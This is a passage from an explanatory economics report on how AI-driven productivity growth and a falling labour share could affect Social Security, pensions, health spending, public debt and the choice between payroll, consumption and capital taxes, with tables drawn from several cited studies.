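| Wage growth per year, 2035–2100 | Cost over 75 years (% of payroll) | Gap over 75 years (% of payroll) | Deficit in 2100 (% of payroll) | Combined reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53% | 19.43 | 5.61 | 8.94 | 2034 |
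| 1.14% | 18.10 | 4.42 | 6.57 | 2034 |
| 1.74% | 16.82 | 3.27 | 4.55 | 2035 |

Adding more than half a percentage point to annual growth closes only about a quarter of the gap and delays the depletion of the reserves by a year. Each additional 0.1 points of growth narrows the gap by 0.19% of payroll. If that held for much larger changes, wages would have to grow by almost 3.5% a year until 2100 to close the whole gap. American productivity grew by only 2.8% a year during the boom from 1948 to 1973. Very advanced AI might produce faster growth, but it would have to sustain it for decades and raise wages as fast as output.

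In 2026 the Trustees lowered their long-run assumption for the total fertility rate from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman, which widened the gap by 0.33% of payroll. By the same rule of thumb, wages would have to grow about 0.17 percentage points faster every year to offset this.

### How much AI is already in the forecast

The Social Security Trustees already assume some of the growth that people hope AI will bring. The Social Security Administration writes that economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity and for how long. It adds that a temporary boost would help lift growth from its recent slow pace to the average the Trustees assume.

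The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, expects productivity to grow by about 1.3% a year. If it would grow at that rate without a large contribution from AI, AI would have to add about 0.3 points a year just to meet the Trustees' forecast. If wage growth were also 0.3 points lower, the gap would be about 5% of payroll instead of 4.42%. Munnell finds the Trustees' assumption for the next ten years unpersuasive. Productivity growth of 1.9% a year between 2019 and 2024 supports the assumption, although those years include the disruption of the pandemic.

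The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, makes its own projections by simulating individual households. Shin (2026), in *Social Security Outlook, June 2026*, describes the latest one:

| | Trustees | Penn Wharton |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement reserves run out | Late 2032 | February 2033 |
| Combined reserves run out | Mid-2034 | February 2035 |
| Gap over 75 years (% of payroll) | 4.42 | 4.65 |
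| Share of benefits payable when combined reserves run out | 83% | 86% |
| Share of benefits payable in 2100 | 65% | 60% |
| Children per woman in the long run | 1.75 | About 1.6 |
| Gain in life expectancy for men aged 65, by 2100 | 4.4 years | 1.6 years |

The totals are close partly because two differences offset each other. Penn Wharton expects fewer births than the Trustees do, which leaves fewer workers later in the century, but it also expects pensioners to die sooner. If the Trustees are right about life expectancy and Penn Wharton is right about births, the gap will be larger than either projects. Both project similar wage growth.

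Penn Wharton's 2025 projection already included an estimate of the gains from generative AI. To test the effect of larger gains, its *The Long-Term Outlook for Social Security* (Shin, 2025) added another 0.1 points a year to wage growth, which in effect more than doubles the estimated future gains from AI. This reduced the gap from 4.20% to 4.05% of payroll. A much bigger boost is plausible, since the original estimate was small and AI has improved a great deal since, but even one ten times as large would leave most of the gap because of the way benefits are indexed.

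If the government waits until 2034 to see whether AI raises productivity enough, the tax increase needed to make Social Security solvent would grow from 4.25 percentage points to 4.9, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026). By the Trustees' rule of thumb, wages would have to grow about a third of a percentage point faster every year to make up for that delay.

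Other countries' rules give different results. Under the "triple lock" that Britain adopted in 2011, the state pension rises each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%. Suppose that prices rise by 2% a year while wages rise by 1% in one year and 4% in the next. Wages end up about 5% higher, but pensions, which rise by 2.5% and then 4%, end up 6.6% higher, so the tax rate needed to pay for them rises even if the population does not age. If AI made wages grow faster than both prices and 2.5% every year, pensions would rise at the same rate as wages. The tax rate would then stop rising for this reason, but it would not fall. France's main scheme, by contrast, adjusts pensions only for prices, and does the same to the past earnings from which it calculates new pensions. Faster growth therefore reduces the cost of pensions relative to wages by more in France than in the United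 States.

### Care, health and other services

Productivity growth does less to pay for public services than for pensions. A government can limit pension increases to inflation, but it cannot do this with nurses' pay for long, because their pay has to keep up with wages in other jobs (Baumol's cost disease).

Suppose the country with 100 workers employs one of them as a carer for every six pensioners and pays carers the average wage. With 30 pensioners it needs five carers, and a tax of 5% of wages pays for them. With 60 pensioners it needs ten carers and a tax of 10%, whether the average wage is 100 or 200. The tax can fall only if each carer looks after more people or if pensioners need less care.

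The combined cost of care and wage-indexed pensions rises from 20% to 40% of wages over 30 years. Workers then keep 60% of their pay instead of 80%, so their wages have to rise by a third to leave them no worse off. That takes growth of almost 1% a year, compared with 0.65% for pensions alone. If pensions follow prices instead and wages grow by 2% a year, the combined tax rate still rises to 27%.

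Schools and police forces also have to pay wages that keep up with those elsewhere. Reuters' *What AI windfall?* (2026) reports that Kent Smetters, the director of Penn Wharton, expects AI to have only a tiny effect on American public debt over ten years, partly for this reason.

Health care is the largest of these costs in the United States. The hospital fund of Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, will run out of reserves in the second quarter of 2033, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The CBO assumes that Medicare's long-run spending per person will rise with GDP per person plus an additional amount, because health costs have usually grown faster than the economy. Under that assumption, economic growth never makes Medicare cheaper relative to GDP.

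In one model, faster productivity growth makes the budget worse. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) compares productivity growth of 1.8% and 2.7% a year. With the faster growth, GDP per person in 2035 is about 8% higher, but the federal deficit is 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%, because health care becomes more expensive and the government pays more interest on its debt. The model assumes that productivity rises in the rest of the economy but not in health care, which has been slow to adopt AI. That may be reasonable for the next few years, but it rules out the savings AI could bring in the sector where the government most needs them. Administration accounts for about a quarter of health spending, and much of it is office work that AI can already do.

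AI could raise or lower health spending. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) simulates how AI could affect spending on older Americans by changing death rates, the price of care and the demand for it. By 2044, the yearly deficit could be larger by 1.63% of GDP or smaller by 0.82%, depending on how AI changes these factors. Cheaper treatment saves money, but treatment that keeps more people alive adds to spending on pensions and medical care. Spending that rises for this reason reflects a benefit to the people who live longer rather than a failure of AI.

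### Public debt

Governments can also borrow to pay for ageing. What matters for debt is its size relative to the economy, which changes from year to year like this:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + deficit before interest

Suppose debt equals 100% of GDP, the interest rate and the growth rate are both 4%, and the government balances its budget apart from interest. Debt then stays at 100% of GDP. If growth rises to 4.5% and interest rates do not change, debt falls to about 87% of GDP in 30 years. But if interest rates also rise to 4.5%, it stays at 100%. Faster growth often raises interest rates, because companies want to borrow more to invest and households that expect to be richer save less. Spending on data centres and power stations could push rates up further.

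Dynan and colleagues estimated how AI could affect US federal debt, which the CBO expects to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They assumed that AI raises annual growth in total factor productivity in most private business by half a percentage point, on top of the 0.1 points that the CBO already includes for the next decade. If everybody's income rises in proportion, GDP is 16% higher after 30 years. Debt is 39 percentage points lower, at about 136% of GDP, so AI would prevent roughly half of the expected increase.

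Only 2 of the 39 points come from higher tax revenue relative to GDP, and 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. If interest rates did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower.

The remaining 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security benefits lag behind wages, fewer people qualify for help with health costs, and budgets for defence, roads and research do not keep pace with GDP. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would see this as a continuation of present policy. For several decades, Congress has kept most spending outside the large pension and health programmes roughly stable relative to GDP. If it kept all non-interest spending at the share of GDP forecast without the extra growth, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

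Forecasts for the next ten years vary widely. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that, in the most favourable case, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would cut the yearly deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but that side effects of AI could cancel more than half of this gain. According to *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026), these include 3 million more people of retirement age by 2036, about $60 billion a year in additional interest and over $350 billion in military spending over a decade. The others are job losses and a shift of income from wages to profits, which would mean that wages had not kept up with productivity.

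The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, based its estimates on a survey of economists and AI experts. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) reports that Yale's middle forecast for productivity reduces the deficit by 1.6% of GDP by 2035, but by only 0.8% if some workers lose their jobs and the government supports them. In Yale's most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt stops rising as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Gaudette and Moller assumed much smaller productivity gains in their own estimate and found that debt would be $435 billion lower by 2035, a reduction equal to about 1% of current US debt.

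In February 2026 Reuters asked the OECD and three economists to estimate how AI could affect government debt. The OECD expects debt across its members to rise from 110% of output to about 150% by 2036, or to about 140% if an AI boom also creates jobs. Two of the economists thought that American debt might rise only to about 120% of output in the best case, and the third saw little change. One of the two, Idanna Appio, a fund manager formerly of the New York Federal Reserve, still said that "our fiscal problems are well beyond what productivity can fix". The other, Kevin Khang of the fund company Vanguard, thinks it most likely that AI will raise American growth to 3% a year until 2040.

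| | Where | Year | Debt without the AI gain (% of GDP) | Debt with it (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, in Reuters | OECD countries | 2036 | 150 | 140 |
| Khang, in Reuters | United States | Late 2030s | 180 | 120 |
| Dynan and colleagues, half a point more productivity growth | United States | 2056 | 175 | 136 |
| Dynan and colleagues, one point more | United States | 2056 | 175 | 81 |

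Khang's two figures are further apart than the OECD's partly because he assumes that if AI brings smaller gains than expected, growth will slow and worried investors will demand higher interest rates. The OECD's figures are also averages across countries that could benefit very differently. Its research suggests that AI could raise productivity in Britain as much as in the United States, but only half as much in Italy and Japan, where companies adopt it more slowly and the industries that could benefit are smaller. Italy and Japan also have some of the world's oldest populations, so the countries whose public finances are most strained by ageing may gain the least from AI.

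The last row of the table is the most optimistic estimate. Annual productivity growth is one percentage point higher, GDP after 30 years is 35% higher than it would otherwise be, and the additional income goes to the best-off fifth of households, as both wages and profits. Because these households pay higher tax rates than average, the government collects more than it would if everybody shared the gain. American debt would then be lower relative to GDP than it is today, even with an older population. But this case also relies on benefits and services falling behind the rest of the economy. The Social Security pension of somebody who had been retired for 20 years would reflect none of the growth since they stopped work.

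## What happens to pensions if the gains go to owners instead of workers?

In the examples so far, wages rose in line with productivity. If machines do the additional work and their owners keep the proceeds, the economy grows but the wages that a payroll tax applies to do not. Measuring both pensions and wages against GDP gives a simple rule:

payroll tax rate = pension spending as a share of GDP ÷ wages as a share of GDP

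If pensions cost 12% of GDP and are funded by a tax on wages, which make up 60% of GDP, the tax rate has to be 20%. If wages fall to 40% of GDP and pensions still cost 12%, the rate has to rise by half, to 30%, even if the number of pensioners stays the same.

Whether pensions go on costing 12% depends on indexation. Suppose national income grows from 100 to 150 while wages stay at 60:

| | National income | Wages | Owners' income | Pensions | Payroll tax | Workers keep |
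|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 20% | 48 |
| Pensions rise with national income | 150 | 60 | 90 | 18 | 30% | 42 |
| Pensions rise with wages | 150 | 60 | 90 | 12 | 20% | 48 |

If pensions are tied to national income, workers take home less than before, even though the country produces 50% more. If pensions are tied to wages, the payroll tax stays at 20%, but pensioners get none of the growth and their share of national income falls from 12% to 8%. Keeping pensions in line with national income costs an additional 6, which is only 12% of the owners' additional 50, but a payroll tax doesn't apply to that income.

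### Is labour's share of income falling?

In the United States, workers are receiving a smaller share of what businesses produce. Workers in businesses outside farming received 52.8% of the value of those businesses' output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That was the lowest share since records began in 1947, down from 63.9% at the start of 2000, as Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports. In the third quarter the share was 1.6% (about 0.9 percentage points) lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

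Another measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. It fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. This measure is lower partly because it excludes self-employed people's earnings.

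Recent productivity growth has raised wages only slightly. Output per hour rose by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), while the labour share fell by 1.8%. Hourly pay, adjusted for the prices that businesses charge, therefore rose by only about 0.4%. That is less than the 0.65% a year needed to leave workers no worse off in the earlier example of a country where the number of pensioners doubles over 30 years.

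AI cannot have caused most of the long decline in the labour share of US national income. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a speech by the Federal Reserve's Barr, who said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it was mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010. Well over half of the drop since 2000 therefore happened before anybody used generative AI at work.

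Economists disagree about the latest drop in workers' share of US income. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, thinks AI has already raised productivity and allowed many companies to delay or reduce hiring (S&P Global, 2026).

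Other explanations predate AI. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Social Security and the Vanishing Paycheck* cites economists who blame companies for passing their gains to shareholders and top executives, and others who blame the suppression of wages since about 1980. Executives' pay counts as wages, so the figures may understate ordinary workers' losses. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found in 2014 that the labour share had fallen around the world, not only in the United States, largely because investment goods had become cheaper, which encourages companies to automate.

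The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects that much of the income that doesn't go to workers doesn't go to capitalists either. Some of it is the rent that homeowners would pay if they did not own their homes, which official statistics count as income. Rental income rose by 92% and wages by 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, according to ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*. ITIF blames a housing shortage. It is right that not all of the decline in workers' share is profit, although profits have also reached a record share. The distinction matters less for a pension scheme, because payroll tax applies to neither homeowners' notional rent nor company profits.

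The base of the American payroll tax has shrunk even faster than the labour share, because high earners' pay has grown faster than the limit on taxable earnings. The tax covered about 90% of earnings in 1983 but 83% by 2020, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking. If employees received 56% of national income in 1983, a typical figure for the post-war decades, the tax applied to about 50% of national income. With the present labour share and coverage, it would apply to about 41%, or nearly a fifth less. Both figures are slightly too high, because part of employees' income is untaxed benefits. Raising the limit until the tax covers 90% of earnings again would close between 22% and 28% of Social Security's 75-year gap.

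### A model with much faster automation

Benzell and colleagues simulated what would happen if the labour share fell much further while populations aged. Their model groups more than 150 countries, with 99% of the world's people, into 17 regions. It is an overlapping-generations model, meaning that it includes people of every age from 0 to 100, who grow up, work, save and retire. They correctly foresee future wages and interest rates, and they invest their savings wherever returns are highest. They migrate only as the United Nations projects.

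Each region produces output Q from capital K and three groups of workers, L₁ to L₃, who have low, middle and high skills. Leaving out some scaling factors, the equation is:

Q = φ × K^α × L₁^β₁ × L₂^β₂ × L₃^β₃

Here φ is the general level of productivity. The exponents add up to 1, and each one equals the share of income that goes to that input. If α is 0.34, the owners of capital receive 34% of income. Automation raises α and lowers the exponents for labour.

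Every year each region uses either its 2017 technology or a newer one with a higher α, whichever produces more. A poor region may turn down the new technology because machines that save labour are of little use where labour is cheap and capital is scarce. Suppose, in a simple version of the model with one kind of worker, that α would rise from 0.34 to 0.60. A region with four units of capital per worker produces 4^0.34, or 1.60 units per worker, with the old technology and 4^0.60, or 2.30, with the new one. A region with half a unit of capital per worker produces 0.79 with the old technology but only 0.66 with the new one.

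Benzell and colleagues compare three speeds of automation. If recent trends continue, the share of American income going to owners of capital rises from 34% in 2017 to 37% in 2050. With "accelerating AI" it reaches 44%, and with "transformative AI" 60%. In all three cases, the technology stops changing after 2050. Even in the fastest case, workers receive 40% of income, so this scenario is much milder than one in which AI can do nearly all paid work.

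The transformative case requires the labour share to fall by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 2017 and 2050. The official labour share for American businesses has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000 and by about 0.9 points in the latest year. The latest fall shows that a decline this fast is possible, though one year is not enough to establish a trend.

### How taxes can fall while the payroll tax rises

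Faster automation makes the United States far richer and lowers its taxes overall, yet the payroll tax goes up:

| United States | 2017 | 2100, recent trends | 2100, accelerating AI | 2100, transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 34% | 37% | 44% | 60% |
| GDP (trillions of 2017 dollars) | 19.5 | 110.7 | 135.9 | 238.0 |
| Taxes on total income | 38.3% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 25.9% |
| Payroll tax on covered earnings | 13.6% | 28.2% | 30.5% | 37.5% |

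The tax rate in the third row is what households pay in income, consumption and payroll taxes as a share of all their income, including income from capital. It leaves out corporate tax. The rate in the last row is the tax on wages below the contribution limit needed to cover a fixed part of the pension bill.

A simplified country shows how one rate can fall as the other rises. It spends 12% of national income on pensions, which it pays for with a payroll tax, and 30% on everything else. Companies pay a tax of 20% on profits, and households pay for the rest:

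| Per 100 of national income | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 63 | 40 |
| Profits | 37 | 60 |
| Pensions and other public spending | 42 | 42 |
| Corporate tax | 7 | 12 |
| Taxes on households | 35 | 30 |
| Payroll tax rate (12 ÷ wages) | 19% | 30% |

As profits grow, corporate tax brings in more revenue, so the government can cut taxes on households. But the payroll tax still has to raise 12 from a smaller wage bill.

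The fall in the model is much steeper than in this example. One likely reason is foreign ownership. In the model, foreigners own more than half of the capital in the United States by 2100, even if automation only follows recent trends. The American government taxes the profits on all of that capital, while its spending follows its residents' smaller income. Benzell and colleagues credit economic growth with the lower tax burden, but part of the relief for households is a shift to corporate tax, which their measure omits.

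American workers also end up better off in the model, despite the higher payroll tax. In 2100 they would earn about 96 trillion dollars (40% of 238 trillion), compared with about 70 trillion (63% of 111 trillion) if recent trends continue. Even if the payroll tax applied to all their pay, they would keep about 60 trillion, compared with 50 trillion under recent trends. Wages rise because each worker has far more capital to work with.

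The payroll tax still rises because Benzell and colleagues link pensions to national income per person, which grows faster than wages. A government could keep pensions generous by paying for more of them from general taxes, which is easier when those taxes are falling. Benzell and colleagues conclude that pensions need money from taxes on consumption or capital.

Governments may be reluctant to fund pensions from general taxes instead of workers' contributions, because pensions would then have to compete with other spending. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to feel that they had bought their pensions with their own contributions, so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

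### Europe, China and the rest of the world

In Western Europe, the wage base becomes too small to pay for pensions. The payroll tax would have to reach 40.1% by 2050 even if automation follows recent trends. With transformative AI, combined taxes on labour would approach or exceed 100%. Benzell and colleagues therefore cap the payroll tax at 45% in their model and cut all pensions by the same proportion to balance the scheme.

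If recent trends continue, Western Europe's payroll tax is 42.5% in 2100. Transformative AI lowers the labour share there from about 61% to 40%, which by itself would push the tax to about 65%. By this rough calculation, a 45% tax would pay for only about 70% of benefits. The actual cut is probably smaller, because the American rate rises to 37.5%, not the 44% that the labour share alone implies. Western Europe would be cutting pensions even though its households' overall tax burden was 36.2% of income, instead of the 56.7% expected under recent trends.

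This result depends on keeping pensions as generous as they were in 2017, which European governments do not plan to do. Benzell and colleagues also tested official projections of pension spending, which assume that pensions will fall relative to incomes. Under those projections, with automation on its recent trend, Western Europe's payroll tax in 2050 is 26.9% instead of 40.1%. For 2100 it is 28.7%, and scaling that figure for transformative AI gives about 44%. This is just below the 45% limit, so Europe could avoid further pension cuts, largely because it has already planned some.

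China adopts the new technology in 2024 if automation follows recent trends, but not until 2042 with transformative AI. A more capital-intensive technology is less suited to a low-wage country, so China waits until its wages have risen. In the meantime, savings that would have paid for Chinese factories go to countries that have already adopted the technology. Chinese output is 17% lower in 2050 than on recent trends, but 39% higher by 2100. The payroll tax in 2050 is at the 45% limit instead of 30.5%.

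The Chinese delay is one of the model's least convincing results. China already leads the world in adopting robots, although its wages are far below those in the United States. In the model, a region must adopt the new technology across its whole economy or not at all, but a real country can automate its car factories long before its farms.

Because of the same competition for capital, transformative AI hardly raises world output at first. In 2050 American output is 90% higher than on recent trends, but world output is only 2% higher. The United States and other early adopters attract investment from everywhere else, and output in Sub-Saharan Africa falls by a fifth. Americans also save less in the early decades because they expect to be richer later. As the world gradually builds more capital, the gain in world output grows to 23% by 2100.

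Transformative AI would raise world output by more than enough to offset the additional ageing and population loss in the UN's newer projections. World output in 2100 would be 942 trillion dollars with transformative AI and the 2024 projections, compared with 852 trillion with automation on its recent trend and the more populous 2017 projections. But the gains are very uneven. Income per person in Sub-Saharan Africa would be 1.6% of the American level with transformative AI, compared with 4.6% on recent trends.

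Benzell and colleagues choose capital's share of income, so their model cannot show how likely that share is to reach 60%. Based on a study of French factories, they also assume that moving one percentage point of income from labour to capital raises output by 0.3% if nothing else changes. At that rate, the new technology would directly add only about 7% to American output in 2050. Nearly all of the 90% gain comes from additional capital, so restrictions on foreign investment could make the gain much smaller. AI that also sped up research could make it larger, but the model leaves this out.

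Population affects the American payroll tax rate about as much as AI does. Transformative AI would add about 9 percentage points to the rate in 2100. If automation continues on its recent trend, ending immigration would add about 6 points, and a worldwide drop in fertility of half a child per woman would add about 7.

### Pensions that come from savings

Funded pensions own shares and bonds, so they can gain when income shifts from workers to owners, even though that shift reduces payroll tax revenue. The outcome depends on the return on savings, which ageing and AI push in opposite directions.

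As a population ages, savings grow because people build up wealth for retirement, but there are fewer workers to use the machines those savings pay for. In Benzell and colleagues' model, if automation follows recent trends, the worldwide return on capital after inflation and corporate tax falls from 5.9% in 2017 to 2.8% in 2050 and 1.6% in 2100. If AI is transformative instead, it increases the demand for capital, so the return is 7.4% in 2050 and about 6% in 2100.

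The rate of return greatly affects how much people have to save for a pension. Suppose someone earns 100 a year for 40 years and wants a pension of 50 a year for the next 20. They have to save about 15% of their pay if the return is 1.6%, but less than 4% if it is 6%.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, reaches the same conclusion about returns with a smaller model. The model has two generations, workers and pensioners, and treats AI as a separate kind of capital. Better AI raises the return on all capital, and most of all on AI itself. Longer lives lead people to save more for retirement, which lowers returns. Yango proves that these effects do not depend on the exact form of people's preferences.

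In the model, people also choose how many children to have. AI raises fertility slightly because it makes households richer. Longer lives lower it because people save more for a longer retirement and put less money and time into raising children. AI could therefore slow population decline a little, but this depends on wages. If AI can replace workers very easily, wages and fertility both fall in the model. Yango considers this implausible because the ease of replacement would have to be far above standard estimates. But those estimates come from past technology, and AI that could do nearly all paid work would be much easier to substitute for people. The model also covers a single closed economy, so savings cannot move abroad.

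Economists disagree about whether ageing will lower returns on capital. Adrien Auclert and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the return will be higher in 2100 than it is now. Benzell and colleagues object that this study compares long-run outcomes without following the decades in between, and does not treat the United States as fully open to foreign savings. On either view, fast automation should help people who save for retirement.

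An AI boom will not help every saver equally. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value, so someone who retires with a fund full of old bonds just as AI takes off could lose money. The gains also go to whoever owns the capital, wherever they live. If automation follows recent trends, about a third of Chinese savings would be abroad by 2100. Chinese savers could therefore profit from American AI even while China had difficulty funding its public pensions from payroll taxes.

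Many people have few savings. Private retirement savings in the United States belong overwhelmingly to people who are already well off, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, and many others have only Social Security. Across the OECD, people over 65 get 83% of their income from state transfers and work, and 17% from private pensions and other savings. If income moved from wages to capital, the pensioners hurt most by a weaker public scheme would gain the least from higher returns.

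### Would tax revenue really fall?

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026) argues that governments should not redesign their taxes for a collapse in wages. Its case rests on a simple calculation of American tax revenue over ten years. The calculation starts with a labour share of 57% and revenue of $4.7 trillion, about 17% of GDP. It assumes a 17% tax on labour income and no tax on income that shifts away from labour.

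Under these assumptions, each percentage point off the labour share reduces revenue by about 1%, but the economy keeps growing at its average rate since 2004. So the labour share would have to fall to about 52% after one year, 47% after two or 21% after ten to bring revenue below 4.7 trillion dollars. ITIF considers this close to impossible, because the share fluctuated mostly between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023.

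The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, since profits do pay some tax. But its test is very easy to pass, because government revenue only has to match today's dollar amount. ITIF's figures imply growth of about 4.4% a year, including inflation. After ten years of 2.5% inflation, $4.7 trillion would buy about 22% less. There would also be more pensioners, and they would expect pensions that reflected higher prices and perhaps higher incomes.

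If public spending has to keep pace with GDP, a much smaller decline in the labour share would strain public finances. In ITIF's own model, a fall from 57% to 50% reduces revenue by 7%, or about 1.2% of GDP. For comparison, the OECD expects ageing to raise yearly spending on pensions and health by 3% of GDP by 2060.

The 21% figure also refers to all federal revenue, much of which does not come from wages. Revenue from a payroll tax falls in direct proportion to the labour share. With ITIF's starting point and growth rate, the share needed after ten years depends on what the payroll tax has to pay for:

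| What payroll tax revenue has to match after ten years | Labour share needed |
|---|---|
| The same number of dollars as today | 37% |
| The same purchasing power (2.5% inflation) | 47% |
| The same share of GDP | 57% |
| A share of GDP that is a tenth higher, because there are more pensioners | 63% |

In the last case, the labour share would have to rise just to keep the payroll tax rate unchanged, and any fall would widen the gap.

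ITIF's stronger argument is that workers who lose their jobs to AI will mostly find others, as workers did after earlier waves of technology. If they do, the labour share may not fall much further. But workers can all find new jobs and still receive a smaller share of income. The American labour share has fallen by 11 percentage points since 2000 without mass unemployment.

Total tax revenue may hold up even if payroll taxes do not. Dynan and colleagues estimate that this would happen if the gains went to the best-off households. Similarly, in Benzell and colleagues' model, the US government as a whole can easily afford its spending, but its pension scheme runs short of money.

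Countries without large AI companies are in a weaker position. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated six scenarios for an average OECD country. Most OECD countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so they lose revenue when income moves from wages to profits. If the profits go to companies based abroad, the government may not be able to tax them at all. It also collects little when people benefit from AI through free services or lower prices.

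In the cases Ieong and colleagues consider, total tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly unchanged to 15% lower. If the government also supports people who lose their jobs, the worst case is equivalent to a 28% loss. They stress that these are not predictions, and the results vary widely with the assumptions. An ageing country that buys its AI from American companies could face higher pension costs while being able to tax less of the income from automation.

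## What could governments tax or own instead of wages?

Across the OECD, personal income tax and social security contributions each supply about a quarter of tax revenue, according to ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, and much of both comes from wages. In the United States, taxes on labour provide about three quarters of federal revenue, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). If wages shrink as a share of national income, governments can tax spending, profits, land or machines. They can also own part of the companies that profit.

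A longer paper by the same economists, *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), compares these options at two stages of automation. In the first stage, machines do most work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output, for example by building more data centres for their own purposes.

### The most that labour taxes can raise

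A tax on wages cannot raise more than the total of all wages, and it raises less than that because people work less as the rate goes up. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the amount of labour people supply is:

L = L₀ × (1 − τ)^ε

Here τ (tau) is the tax rate, L₀ is how much people would work without the tax, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly they respond to it. Less labour also means less output. If α is the capital share and the amount of capital does not change, tax revenue is proportional to:

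τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))

A low rate collects little from each hour of work, while a very high one leaves few hours to tax. Revenue peaks in between:

best rate for revenue = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α))

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Capital share | Rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 75% | 50% |
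| 60% | 83% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

As the capital share approaches 100%, the most that labour taxes can raise approaches zero, even though the government takes almost all of every wage. All American taxes together raise about 25% of GDP. In this example, labour taxes could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%. Public finances would come under strain long before then, because few voters would accept a tax rate of 75% or more on ordinary wages.

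If AI made the economy several times larger, labour taxes might still raise as much money as they do now, even if they were a smaller share of output. That could pay for pensions that rise with prices, but not for pensions that rise with national income.

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes, such as value-added tax (VAT), to become the main revenue source in the first stage. They prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A consumption tax that adds 25% to prices is equivalent to a 20% tax (0.25 ÷ 1.25) on both wages and existing wealth.

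Suppose a worker earns 100 and a pensioner has 100 in the bank. With the 25% consumption tax, each can buy goods worth 80 before tax. A 20% tax on wages and a one-time 20% levy on savings would also leave each of them with 80 to spend.

This still holds if the worker saves. Under the consumption tax, the worker invests the 100 until it doubles, and the 200 buys goods worth 160. Under the wage tax, the worker invests 80, which doubles to 160. A consumption tax therefore does not discourage saving. A 20% tax on investment income does, because it takes nothing from a worker who spends the 100 at once and 20 from one who waits for it to double.

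The wealth component of a consumption tax matters most in an automated economy, because it reaches owners who earn no wages. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, a government could keep raising the consumption tax and pay the revenue back to everyone in equal amounts. This would make everyone's consumption nearly equal without reducing people's incentive to invest.

Real consumption taxes reach their limits much sooner. Replacing all American taxes would need a rate of about 37.5%, because consumption is about two thirds of income. High rates encourage smuggling and undeclared sales, and they push people to do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. The economic loss from these distortions grows roughly with the square of the rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the loss. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood accept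 some tax on ordinary capital income as a second-best option. They also suggest higher rates on things that are hard to hide, such as digital services.

Weinzierl (2025), commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that such refinements would be worth the trouble. He points out that most rich countries already have VAT and could need only fairly low rates if AI makes everyone much richer.

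In an ageing country, a more serious problem is that some pensioners would be taxed twice. Someone who retires just as a 25% consumption tax replaces payroll tax has already paid payroll tax on a lifetime of wages, and their savings then buy a fifth less. Pensioners who live mainly on state pensions would lose much less if those pensions rise with prices, including the increase caused by the tax. Most of the burden would therefore fall on retired people with savings, who are generally better off. Some would consider this an advantage, since it moves part of the cost of ageing from workers to wealthy pensioners. A government could phase the tax in slowly, or make it progressive by taxing each person's income minus net savings at rising rates.

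### Who still spends when wages fall?

Consumption taxes would not necessarily fail along with payroll taxes. People who lose their wages have less to spend, but the income they lose goes to somebody else, and consumption tax revenue depends on how much of it the new recipients spend.

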